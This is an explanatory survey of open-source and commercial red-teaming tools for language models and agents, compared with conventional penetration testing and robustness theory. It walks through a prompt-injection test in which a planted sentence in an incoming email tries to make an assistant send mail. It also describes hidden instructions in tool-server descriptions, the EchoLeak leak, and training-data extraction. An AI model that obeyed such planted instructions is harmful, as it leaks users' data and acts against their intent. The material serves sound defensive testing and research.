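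Promptfoo caches replies by default to save time and money. This can mislead security testers, because a repeated run may reuse a stored answer instead of querying the model again. OpenAI is closing its own evaluation product, Evals, and recommends Promptfoo as the replacement. In its guide for developers making the switch, OpenAI (2026) runs new evaluations with the cache turned off and tells users to validate any judge before relying on it to detect that a product has got worse.

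Cost limits how many tests a team can run at every build. If 200 test inputs are each run five times and a model judges every reply, one build needs 2,000 model calls. A practical compromise is to run a short list of tests on every change and a broader scan overnight. Rubinlake recommends running PyRIT nightly or before a release and having a security engineer review the findings, because the scores vary too much to be used to block a release automatically.

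### One test of an email assistant

Suppose a company is building an assistant that can read a mailbox, summarise messages and send mail. To test whether an incoming message can make the assistant send something the user did not ask for, a tester creates a separate mailbox with invented contents.

For the attack, the tester writes an ordinary message about a delivery date and adds one sentence asking any program that reads the message to send a one-word note to a second address, which the tester also controls. If the attack works, the only result is a harmless email.

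The tester then prepares ten versions of the message. One has the sentence in the signature, another in an attachment and another in a different language. The placement matters because a filter may inspect the body of a message and ignore its attachments.

The tester writes an adapter to connect the assistant to the testing software. This is a short piece of code that starts the assistant, passes on a request and returns what the assistant did. Each run begins with a new session, so earlier runs can't influence it. The simulated user makes an innocent request for a summary of today's messages. To carry it out, the assistant opens the mailbox and reads the planted message along with the others.

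Microsoft's *RAMPART Documentation* contains a very similar example, in which an agent summarises quarterly reports. The scoring rule, ToolCalled("send_email"), checks whether the agent used its email function, so no judge is needed. Summarising a report doesn't require sending email, so any use of that function counts as a failure. If the simulated user had asked the agent to reply to a colleague, the same rule would raise a false alarm, and the tester would also have to check the recipient.

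The wording of the summary doesn't affect the verdict. An assistant may write a perfect summary and still send the note, or it may mention the strange sentence in the summary and send nothing. garak, or PyRIT on its own, would normally have scored the written answer, so it could have got both cases wrong.

Microsoft warns that this rule works only if the adapter reports the agent's tool calls. An adapter that leaves them out will make every agent look safe. A careful tester therefore starts with a request that should produce an email, and checks that the rule detects the email.

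If the tester runs each of the ten versions 20 times and the assistant sends the note in 30 of the 200 runs, the attack success rate is 15% by attempt. If all 30 successes came from the three versions with attachments, the rate is 30% by version, and the developers know to examine how the assistant handles attachments. They might require the assistant to ask the user before it sends anything. They can then repeat the same 200 runs and check that the assistant still sends mail when the user wants it to.

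### Tools for agents

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released AgentDojo in 2024 to make tests of this kind comparable between agents. It simulates an office with email and a calendar, a chat workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 security tests that combine such a task with an instruction hidden in the data the agent will read. After each run, ordinary program code checks the state of the simulated world, such as whether money has gone to the attacker's account.

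AgentDojo also measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. This prevents the common error of giving a perfect security score to an agent that refuses to do anything. AgentDojo includes several attacks as fixed templates, and researchers can add their own for a particular defence. With the templates alone, it is a static test. A company also can't learn from AgentDojo how its own agent behaves, because the test uses simulated tools instead of the company's.

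Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024, is a general framework for evaluating models. Its role resembles that of Armory and Dioptra for classifiers. The tester supplies a dataset, a solver (the procedure the model or agent follows for each item) and a scorer. Inspect runs the test, confines any code the agent executes to an isolated container and records each step, so testers can see whether an agent failed because of the attack or because a tool crashed. Testers choose the attacks, which they can write themselves or take from a shared collection that includes a version of AgentDojo.

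Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, from 2025, also examines the software around the model. It identifies programs used to serve models or build agents, and checks their versions against a list of known vulnerabilities. It also inspects servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads before using the tool. AI-Infra-Guard includes jailbreak tests too, but its infrastructure scan distinguishes it from the other tools here. That scan covers part of what the NIST taxonomy leaves to conventional security.

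Microsoft released RAMPART (Risk Assessment & Measurement Platform for Agentic Red Teaming), which builds on PyRIT, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes PyRIT as a tool for security researchers who look for unknown weaknesses from outside after a system has been built, and RAMPART as a tool for engineers who are still building one. The engineers write and run the tests, and treat a failure like any other bug.

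RAMPART tests run in pytest, which many Python developers already use for ordinary tests. Engineers can add a security test in the same code change that gives an agent a new tool. Microsoft distinguishes attacks from probes, using "probe" in a different sense from garak. An attack looks for bad behaviour, so detection means that the agent is unsafe, whereas detection in a probe means that the agent is safe because it showed the behaviour it should.

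RAMPART's most mature attacks are prompt injections, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks. According to Microsoft, RAMPART has a built-in option to place test documents in OneDrive, the company's file-storage service, so that the agent can find the hostile text where a real attack might appear. Engineers can also combine scoring rules, for example to fail the agent only if it sends mail and the recipient is outside the company.

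An agent may resist an attack nine times and fail the tenth, so RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a threshold. Microsoft gives the example of an action that must be safe in at least 80% of runs. The email assistant above was safe in 85% of runs and would pass. Yet if each hostile message succeeds with probability 0.15, independently of the others, an attacker who sends ten of them succeeds at least once with probability

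1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

A pass threshold of 80% may be reasonable for the tone of an answer, but it is far too low for sending confidential mail. The number of runs also matters, because an agent that is actually safe only 75% of the time has about a 41% chance of passing an 80% threshold in 20 runs.

RAMPART is probably most useful after a person finds a weakness, because a team can record the finding as a test that runs on every later change. Without this, a finding often stays in a report that few engineers read. Replaying a recorded attack is a static test, so it permanently covers only that attack, not the whole issue as Microsoft claims. The company does recommend checking a fix against variants of the original attack. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the Microsoft team, told IT Brew that "it's really hard to do all these things manually".

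RAMPART is also very new, and Microsoft numbered its first release 0.1.0. In a basic setup it prints only a summary on the screen, and according to Microsoft, teams have to configure structured report files if they want them. Without those files, a team can't later compare a failed run with an earlier one in detail.

| Tool | Maker | Target | Attacks | Scoring | Licence | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
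| garak | NVIDIA | Models and chatbots | Mostly fixed | Mostly rules and small classifiers | Apache 2.0 | 0.17.0 (September 2026) |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Models and chatbots | Fixed or adaptive | Judges and rules | MIT | 1.1.0 (September 2026) |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Models, applications and agents | Fixed or adaptive | Rules and judges | MIT | 0.120.13 (January 2026) or later |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs | Agents in simulated workplaces | Fixed templates; users can add adaptive ones | Code that checks the final state | MIT | First released 2024 |
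| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Models and agents | Whatever the test author supplies | Rules and judges | MIT | First released 2024 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | AI software, tool servers and models | Mostly fixed | Known-vulnerability lists and judges | Open source | First released 2025 |
| RAMPART | Microsoft | Agents in development | Mostly fixed, with repeated runs | Tool calls and their effects | Open source | 0.1.0 (May 2026) |

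### Commercial products

Companies also sell such tests as a service. A buyer's guide by Toolradar divides the market into developer tools with a free core and platforms such as Mindgard, HiddenLayer and Lakera Red for large organisations. The platforms add continuous monitoring, staff who run the tests, and summaries for people who must show that the company complies with a law or standard. These services can save a customer a lot of work, but they don't by themselves make the attacks stronger.

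Several paid products run on the open tools. Microsoft (2025) uses PyRIT in the AI Red Teaming Agent of its Foundry platform, and in November 2025 it released a public preview that extended the Red Teaming Agent to test agents. NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor, still in early access, runs garak's probes and detectors. Like the testbeds that borrow from ART, these products don't give an independent check to a customer who already runs the free tool underneath.

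Other vendors promise tools that depend less on human testers. According to Giskard's *Release Notes*, version 3.1.0 of its Hub has agents that explore a customer's system, build a model of its risks and then choose targeted attacks. A vendor's list of features does not show how many weaknesses a product finds or how many of its alarms are false. To compare two products, a buyer would need to run both with the same budget on one system whose weaknesses are known.

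Even Promptfoo's popularity is hard to judge from published figures. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, claim that it has more than 350,000 developers as users and customers at over 25% of the Fortune 500 (at least 125 companies). The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* gives more than 125,000 developers and 30-plus companies. The two articles may count different things, and none of the figures measures the quality of the tests.

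In March 2026, Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo agreed to sell Promptfoo, the company they founded in 2024, to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) announced that the purchase was subject to closing conditions, and Promptfoo now describes itself on its project page as part of OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the parties did not disclose the terms. OpenAI is integrating Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that build agents.

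The sale gives OpenAI control of a tool that developers use to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors' models. Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep the tool open source and to support many suppliers. The MIT licence offers some protection if that changes, because anyone may copy the existing code and develop it separately. Someone would still have to write new attacks for the copy, and OpenAI now employs the team that has been writing them.

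## How penetration-testing frameworks and cyber ranges differ

garak's developers liken their scanner to nmap and Metasploit, and other tools for testing models also borrow terms from conventional security. The conventional tools have had longer to develop. Metasploit dates from 2003, and security researchers began giving published software flaws a common set of numbers in 1999. The targets differ too. People write ordinary software line by line, so a flaw is usually a mistake at a particular place in the code, where a programmer can correct it. A trained model has no such line to correct.

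### Scanners, exploit modules and fuzzers

A vulnerability scanner finds which machines respond on a network, identifies the programs they run, and looks those programs up in a database of known flaws. The simplest check reads the version number that a program reports. This produces false alarms because Linux distributors often patch an old version without changing its reported number. If the tester supplies a login, the scanner can inspect the installed software directly. For some flaws, it can also send a harmless request to which patched and unpatched programs respond differently.

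Testers use the Metasploit framework to show what an intruder could do with a flaw. H. D. Moore released the first version, and the security company Rapid7 now maintains the framework, which has more than 2,000 exploit modules. Each module contains the attack code for a flaw, along with a few settings such as the target's address. The payload, the code that runs after the break-in, is separate, so a tester can combine one exploit with many payloads. Many modules can check whether a target looks vulnerable without attacking it. The developers rate each exploit's reliability, since a failed attempt may crash the target.

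Scanners and exploit modules target known flaws, whereas a fuzzer looks for new ones. To test a program that opens image files, for example, a fuzzer starts with a few valid images, alters some of their bytes, and records which parts of the program's code run when the program opens the altered files. If a file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. The test oracle is a crash, and developers can build the program with extra checks that turn silent memory errors into crashes. A fuzzer can therefore run for weeks without anyone judging its results, and each finding comes with the file that reproduces it. Google has run fuzzers continuously on open-source projects since 2016 and found thousands of flaws.

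Code coverage is little use for testing a neural network, because practically the same code runs for every input. White-box attacks on classifiers use the gradient as a guide instead. A tester with black-box access to a chatbot has neither coverage nor gradients, which is one reason tools such as PyRIT use a second language model to choose what to try next.

### Emulating an intruder

A real break-in usually takes many steps, and a company wants to know whether its staff would notice them. To help test this, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a catalogue of intruders' techniques called ATT&CK. It groups techniques, such as sending a deceptive email, by tactic. A tactic is the intruder's immediate goal, such as getting in, stealing passwords or moving to another machine. The entries come from reported intrusions, so a bank can look up what a particular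 criminal group has done and test itself against the same techniques.

Caldera, also from MITRE, automates these exercises. The tester installs a small program on each machine and picks or creates an adversary profile, which is a set of actions linked to ATT&CK techniques. Caldera calls the installed programs agents, but they involve no AI. A central server sends out the actions and uses the results, so if one action finds a password, a later one can try it on another machine. The security staff then compare the list of actions with their alarms, and they can rerun the same intrusion after improving their monitoring. Most tools for testing models measure how the model behaves, not whether anyone would notice the attack.

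### Cyber ranges

Some attacks are too risky to run on a working network. Self-spreading malware, for example, could disable the company that ordered the test. In a cyber range, engineers build a copy of the network from virtual machines and real equipment, add simulated users who send email and browse the web, and run the attack there. Afterwards they wipe the machines, and they can rebuild the same network to test a fix.

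DARPA started the National Cyber Range, and the Defense Department's Test Resource Management Center later took it over. According to the center's *National Cyber Range Complex*, the range now consists of several sites joined by a secure network, and the military uses it to test systems, train staff and rehearse missions. Eglin Air Force Base's *Test Resource Management Center National Cyber Range Complex Eglin Site* adds that remote staff and equipment can join an event over the same network.

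Such a facility includes more than software. An older description, the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range*, lists four components: a secure building, an architecture that isolates tests from each other, a set of testing tools, and staff from several disciplines. At that time the range could run up to four tests at once, each at a different level of secrecy. *National Cyber Range Overview* calls realism a special challenge because the Defense Department's networks are so large and varied. A defence that works on the range may therefore still fail on the real networks.

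### One flaw from report to retest

Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, shows how the conventional tools work together. Programs use Log4j to record events, such as the name a visitor typed into a login form. The library also searched the recorded text for special expressions and acted on them. One kind made it fetch an object from a network address, and that object could carry code that the program then ran. To exploit the flaw, an attacker only had to get such an expression into a log.

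Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team privately reported the Log4Shell flaw on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. It became public in early December as CVE-2021-44228. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each flaw its own number, so that a supplier's warning and a scanner's report can use the same number for the same flaw. Log4Shell scored 10.0 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An attacker could exploit it over the internet, without a password or any action by a user, and take complete control of the affected system.

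Scanner makers wrote checks for the flaw within days. A typical check places a harmless lookup in each field of a web request. Each lookup points to a server the tester controls and carries a different label. If the target contacts that server, the flaw is present, and the label identifies the field that let the lookup through. If the target makes no contact, the flaw may still be present, because a firewall may have blocked the outgoing connection. Many teams therefore also searched their disks for copies of the library, which was often bundled inside other companies' products.

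Metasploit's module for Log4Shell goes further than the scanner. It runs its own server, answers the target's request with a payload, and gives the tester a command line on the target, so the tester can demonstrate that the finding matters.

The first fix, Log4j 2.15.0, was incomplete in certain configurations, and the remaining flaw was listed separately as CVE-2021-45046. Version 2.16.0 removed message lookups altogether. A team that replayed the original attack against 2.15.0 would normally have got a clean result, although a variant still worked on some systems. Conventional retests are also mostly static, and they can fail for the same reason as static tests of models. Shared tooling helped here, because once scanner makers had added a check for the second flaw, all their customers could run it.

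### What stays manual

Conventional tools are good at finding failures that software can recognise whatever the program's purpose, such as a crash or an unexpected connection. They often miss business-logic flaws, in which every request is valid but the result is wrong. For example, an online shop might let a customer return an item, keep the discount that depended on buying it, and repeat the process. A scanner would record only successful purchases and refunds. The tester can recognise the loss only by knowing what the shop's owner intended.

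An attack chain combines weaknesses that a scanner might rate as minor individually. For example, a staff directory may reveal how a company forms its usernames, a password-reset page may confirm which usernames exist, and an old remote-access server may require only a password. A skilled tester would see that these weaknesses together could give an attacker access. Caldera can repeat such a chain once someone has described it, but finding a new combination has usually required a person.

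That boundary is moving. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) noted in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that real attackers were already turning to AI systems to assist with or automate parts of an attack. Still, the model-testing tools are fairly compared with conventional security testing that is only partly automated. Like model testing, conventional testing depends on human judgement wherever it is hard to tell whether a test has passed.

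### The machine-learning counterparts

Conventional security relies on several shared arrangements besides its tools. Most of them have a machine-learning counterpart by now, though often a weaker one.

| Arrangement | Conventional security | Machine learning | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared catalogue of flaws | CVE for single flaws, ATT&CK for techniques | MITRE ATLAS for techniques, CVE for flaws in AI products | In use, but weaknesses shared by many models fit badly |
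| Severity score | CVSS | Proposals such as OWASP's AIVSS | No agreed score |
| Reusable exploit | Metasploit module | Attack in ART, probe in garak, technique in PyRIT | Plentiful, but success varies by model |
| Replica environment | Cyber range | Testbeds (Armory, Dioptra) and simulated workplaces (AgentDojo) | Seldom a copy of a whole organisation |
| Disclosure route | Private report, repair, joint publication | Companies' own schemes and a few coordinating teams | Weak where several companies share a flaw |
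| Repair and retest | Patch, then the same check again | Filter, retraining or fewer permissions, then repeated runs | Tools can rerun a test, but the result is usually a rate |

MITRE ATLAS lists techniques for attacking AI systems in the same format as ATT&CK and includes case studies. It grew out of a table of attacks that MITRE, Microsoft and others published in 2020. Some of its tactics match those in ATT&CK, while others, such as gaining access to a model, are specific to AI. A team can use ATLAS to plan a test, but a scanner cannot use it to look up a given chatbot's flaws, because it lists techniques rather than flaws in particular products.

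CVE requires a particular product. Ordinary bugs in AI software easily meet this requirement, as the three in ART show. A prompt injection can meet it too. CVE-2025-32711, often called EchoLeak, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could make the assistant leak internal data after reading a hostile email, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. A jailbreak that works on models from five companies is harder to record, because it isn't a mistake in any one model and because a company can change a hosted model without publishing a new version number.

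Severity is harder still. CVSS measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a chatbot that encourages a user to harm himself may damage none of these in the usual sense. CVSS also has no direct way to express that an attack works one time in ten. OWASP has proposed a score for agents, AIVSS. Its 2025 draft averages the CVSS score with a second score out of ten for traits such as autonomy and access to tools, and then adjusts for how likely attackers are to use the flaw. Before that adjustment, a flaw that scores 9 on CVSS, in an agent that scores 5 on the second scale, gets

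(9 + 5) / 2 = 7.

The flaw now looks less serious than it did under the conventional score. That may be reasonable for an agent with few powers, but a buyer comparing the two scores could easily misread them.

Exploits carry over less well between models than between machines. A Metasploit module should work on most computers running the same unpatched program in the same configuration. ART's attack code also runs on any suitable model, but it has to compute new images each time. A stored jailbreak needs no new computation, but it may fail on the next model for reasons unrelated to any defence, as garak's encoding tests on an old model showed.

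Disclosure depends on someone coordinating the people involved. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, which the US Defense Department funds, has done this for software since 1988. It has since added an AI team, which will analyse and respond to AI security incidents and lead research on reducing the vulnerabilities behind them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. Sinha and colleagues describe a case that shows why coordination matters. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a language model and reported it to OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

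### The review of 168 papers

The SEI also produced the most systematic comparison of the two fields, a 2025 literature review by Anusha Sinha, James Lucassen and colleagues. *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* covers 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. It lists which stages of an exercise each paper mentions, from planning with the client to breaking in and reporting.

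The two sets of papers hardly overlap in content. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a follow-up by several of the same people, all 99 AI papers describe an attack on an AI component and none of the 69 cyber papers does. None of the AI papers reports planning before the exercise, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. The cyber papers cover these stages much more fully.

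Adversa AI, which sells AI security testing, summarises the review in *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*. It counts ten stages in conventional exercises and six in AI ones, which agrees with the four missing stages. It reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks, 1% examined training data, 5% examined the document databases that some chatbots draw on for answers, and eight papers reported responsible disclosure. These figures are second-hand and need some care, partly because Adversa AI also gives the share of jailbreak attacks as 85%, whereas 93 of 99 is 94%.

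Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming lacks a mature set of tools. In their view, most of the open-source tools are research code that often lacks regular maintenance, does not scale to production systems, and ignores the software around the model. They contrast these tools with Metasploit and with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security tools preinstalled.

This was a fair description of part of the field in 2025, and it still fits Armory and CleverHans, but it fits the leading tools for language models less well. NVIDIA still updates garak regularly, RAMPART runs inside ordinary software tests, and AI-Infra-Guard does some of the scanning that is missing from the 99 papers. The lack of agreed methods may be a more lasting problem. According to *AI Red Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, red-teaming practices vary widely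 and few standards are established.

The contrast between the stages is also weaker evidence than it looks. A paper about attacking an AI component is likely to end up in the AI set, so the score of 99 to none partly reflects how anyone would sort the papers. Researchers writing for a machine-learning conference also have little reason to describe a planning meeting. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that companies may do red teaming privately. Reports of conventional penetration tests are also normally confidential, so neither set of papers is a sample of what practitioners do.

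Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) tells testers to begin with what a system can do and where it will run. It says that language models amplify existing security risks as well as adding new ones, and that nobody needs to compute gradients to break an AI system. This approach is closer to conventional practice than most of the 99 papers are. The review is therefore good evidence that academic work on AI red teaming is narrow, but weaker evidence about the work inside large companies.

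### Should the two fields merge?

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming, mainly because attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness lies in the model or in the software around it. A team that tests only the model would also miss cases where two safe components form an unsafe system, or where careful design makes a secure system out of insecure parts.

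Their other reasons are practical. Conventional teams already have rules of engagement, written agreements on what testers may and may not attack and what legal protection they have. AI companies' usage policies often give no such protection to outside researchers acting in good faith. Conventional security has also expanded before to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices. Extending existing institutions should cost less than building separate ones.

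*AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats AI red teaming as part of a software testing and evaluation method that is more than four decades old, and warns AI evaluators against reinventing what already exists. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* calls conventional red teaming relatively mature and the definition of AI red teaming "fuzzier".

The opposing case starts from harms that security teams don't usually handle. Testers of a chatbot may need a psychologist to judge how it responds to a distressed user, or a virologist to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, panellist Gavin Klondike calls AI red teaming more holistic than its conventional counterpart because it includes safety, ethics and the system's behaviour.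 Some people on this side want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws and separate programmes to pay researchers who find them. They fear that following the habits of conventional security would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities are of the same kind even if the systems are not. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, which devotes a long section to risks and failures that conventional software doesn't have. They recommend bringing in the same outside experts and offering support to testers who have to read disturbing material. Three of the seven authors also work at the SEI, whose existing role would grow under their proposal, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

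The case for merging is strongest for deployed agents. The email assistant tested earlier could cause harm through its permissions, its mail server or its model, and one team should examine all three. The case is weaker for questions such as whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, where a network intruder's skills help little. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers a compromise, with one level of testing for the whole system over its lifetime and another for the model, done by teams with several kinds of expertise. Disclosure could also remain partly separate even if the testers shared their tools.

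### Can AI flaws be patched?

People often argue that the fields should stay separate because programmers can patch software but not models. Sinha and colleagues accept much of this argument, noting that adversarial examples have resisted more than a decade of work, whereas a small code change often removes a conventional flaw. But they also give two counterexamples from their own field.

The first is Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory. An attacker's program can measure these traces to work out secret data. Manufacturers cannot remove the guessing without making processors much slower.

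The second is the Border Gateway Protocol, which the internet's networks use to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. The original design has no way to check these announcements, so a false one can divert other people's traffic. Too many networks depend on the protocol for it to be replaced.

Engineers deal with Spectre and the routing protocol's flaws by blocking the particular attacks they know, making others harder to carry out, and adding further layers of protection. Developers of AI systems do much the same. Flaws that can't be completely repaired are therefore not unique to AI, but they are common in models, whereas Spectre and the routing protocol are notable exceptions in conventional security.

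Part of the disagreement comes from the word "patch", which can mean blocking one attack or removing the weakness behind it. When OpenAI patched the extraction of training data, it blocked a known method, but the model had still memorised some of the data, so another method might extract it. Log4Shell arose because a program treated data as instructions, as language models can. Log4j's developers could remove the feature responsible because few users needed lookups inside logged messages, but people use language models for their ability to act on text, so developers can't remove it.

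A company can still repair the system around a model, for instance by making the email assistant ask before it sends anything. Sinha and colleagues recommend such designs, which don't depend on the model being secure. They also suggest recording an unpatchable weakness as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate flaw. Conventional security already does this with CWE, which lists kinds of flaw, and CVE, which lists individual flaws.

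Models that anyone can download are harder to fix because the developer cannot remove a weakness from copies people already have. Many copies of Log4j also stayed vulnerable for a long time, but their owners had a patch they could install.

For testing tools, the practical difference is in how a repair can be checked. A programmer can read the code of Log4j 2.16.0 and see that the vulnerable feature has been removed. After a model has had more safety training, a tester can usually only attack it again and count the successes. Passing that test shows little about attacks the tester didn't try. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues saw one advantage for AI in that its users were not yet tied to insecure designs as the internet is to its routing protocol. That advantage shrinks slightly with each company that connects an agent to its email or code.

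### Counterfit and Arsenal

Engineers had tried to join the two kinds of toolkit before the SEI's review appeared. In 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, an open-source tool for automating security tests of AI systems that had grown out of the company's own red-team work. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021) likened it to Metasploit. Testers ran it from a command line, could use it to try to evade or steal a model, and got a log that helped them understand why the model had failed.

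Counterfit provided a single set of commands for using ART, TextAttack and AugLy, a library that alters images, text and other data, so a penetration tester could attack a model without learning each library or knowing much about machine learning. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (December 2021) announced an update to Counterfit and a framework to help organisations audit the security of their AI systems.

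In 2023, MITRE and Microsoft connected Counterfit to Caldera through a plug-in called Arsenal. MITRE's *Arsenal* describes actions based on the techniques in ATLAS, beginning with reconnaissance of a victim's remote services. A later action builds a Counterfit target and attacks it. In principle, a tester could find a model server on a company's network and attack the model in one automated exercise. The plug-in could also set up practice targets, including a server that runs a model and a storage system that holds its data, which made it a small cyber range for machine learning. It combined scanning with an attack on a model, and the SEI's reviewers later found no paper that did both.

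Arsenal didn't become a standard part of Caldera. MITRE told users that it required extra installation steps and depended on Counterfit. According to Ecosyste.ms's November 2024 record of the project, the code was last changed on 7 August 2023, about five months after the launch. The project had 85 stars, a rough measure of interest among developers, and eight people had made their own copies of the code.

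Microsoft once said that Counterfit would become part of a wider set of tools, but by January 2025 its red team relied heavily on PyRIT. Timing may explain much of this, because Arsenal appeared a few months after ChatGPT, when companies were turning to language models, and Counterfit's libraries were mainly for attacking classifiers. Arsenal was also fragile because it needed Caldera and Counterfit, and Counterfit needed ART and TextAttack, so a change in any of them could break an exercise. A team that wants such a combined test in 2026 would probably have to write its own code to connect AI-Infra-Guard for the servers, PyRIT or RAMPART for the agent, and Caldera for the rest of the network.

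## What a passed test can and cannot prove

Passing a test without any failures can be evidence that a model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends partly on mathematics that applies to any test and partly on whether anyone can say exactly what a failure is.

### The worst case

An attacker needs only one input that works, so robustness is a worst-case property. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, express it for a classifier f roughly as

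R(f) = E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum taken over all x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here x is an ordinary image with the correct label y, D measures the size of a change, and E averages over images. If the loss L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, R(f) is the true failure rate, meaning the share of images that at least one allowed change causes the model to mislabel. True robust accuracy is 1 − R(f). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) built adversarial training around the same maximum. In this training, developers look for the parameters that minimise the worst-case loss.

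Nobody can find the maximum by trying every image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and a limit of 8/255 leaves up to 17 possibilities for each, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures. An attack examines a tiny fraction of them and returns one, A(x). Since A(x) is itself an allowed image,

L(f(A(x)), y) ≤ max L(f(x′), y).

The failure rate across the test images under any one attack is therefore a lower bound on the true failure rate. In the earlier AutoAttack example, the classifier got 500 of 1,000 images wrong after four attacks, so its true failure rate on those 1,000 images is between 50% and 100%. A fifth attack could raise the lower bound but not reduce it.

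A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that image, because anyone can rerun it. An unsuccessful attack may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Passing a test is therefore much stronger evidence of robustness when the attack has a record of breaking weak defences. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new defences are robust, and that a standard attack breaks 60% of the other 900. The 100 robust defences pass, but so do 360 weak ones, so only 22% of the defences that pass are robust. If the attack broke 95% of the weak ones instead, 69% of the defences that pass would be robust.

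Developers can also unintentionally make the problem worse. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe every practical attack as a substitute for the true worst case. A team that adjusts its defence until the standard attack fails may have improved only its score against that attack.

Random testing is weaker still. As Carlini and colleagues note in their 2019 guide, if a system fails on one input in a billion, a test with a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches for that input may find it much sooner. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. They also insist that the defender state a threat model, because otherwise nobody can refute the defender's claim. A pass applies only to that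 threat model.

### Recognising a failure

The lower bound assumes that the test oracle is right. Conventional testers can often use the crashes that a fuzzer looks for as an oracle that is reliable and easy to check. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, notes that checking for crashes still misses some memory faults, because an overflow may replace one valid address with another and let the program finish normally with a wrong result.

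In any software, wrong results are harder to recognise than crashes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), an essay by a researcher who tests compilers, calls this the oracle problem and describes some clever solutions. One of them lets a tester check a database without knowing how many rows should meet a condition. In the query language SQL, any condition is true, false or unknown for each row, so the tester can run three queries, one for each case, and compare the combined rows with the whole table. If a table has 1,000 customers and the three queries return 600, 340 and 50, the database has a bug.

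A tester can apply this idea to a chatbot, for example by checking that if it refuses a request in English, it also refuses it in French. But a chatbot that answers a dangerous request in both languages would pass. The check finds only inconsistency, so someone still has to decide which requests the chatbot should refuse.

An image classifier's output can be checked against the correct label, but there is no equivalent for deciding whether an answer is "harmful". An answer about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed may be safety advice or instructions, depending on the detail, the purpose and the reader. It is just as hard to decide whether an action taken on real email is "against the user's intent". A message that asks the assistant to confirm a meeting is an instruction from a third party, as an attack would be, but the user may well want the assistant to follow it.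 The test of the email assistant avoided this difficulty because the tester had set up a task in which any outgoing message was wrong.

The measured failure rate also stops being a lower bound on the true rate if the judge counts harmless answers as successful attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating the same requests appeared to succeed for 100% of them when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but for 50% when the judge was a language model.

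### The argument of Rando and colleagues

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that research on attacking and defending large language models (LLMs) has taken on problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those for classifiers.

Their argument about definition starts from ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. The limit was always artificial, but a robust model had to withstand small changes, and everyone could measure this in the same way. A jailbreak can use any text. Some of these texts are trivial, such as a request to repeat a harmful sentence the user has just supplied, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model. Studying this for a classifier would be pointless, since the attacker could train it to be inaccurate.

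Privacy tests are also harder to interpret for language models. A model can learn the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews and encyclopedia articles, so its ability to recount the plot doesn't prove that the book was in its training set. Developers seldom publish their training data, so a tester may have no set of texts known to have been left out.

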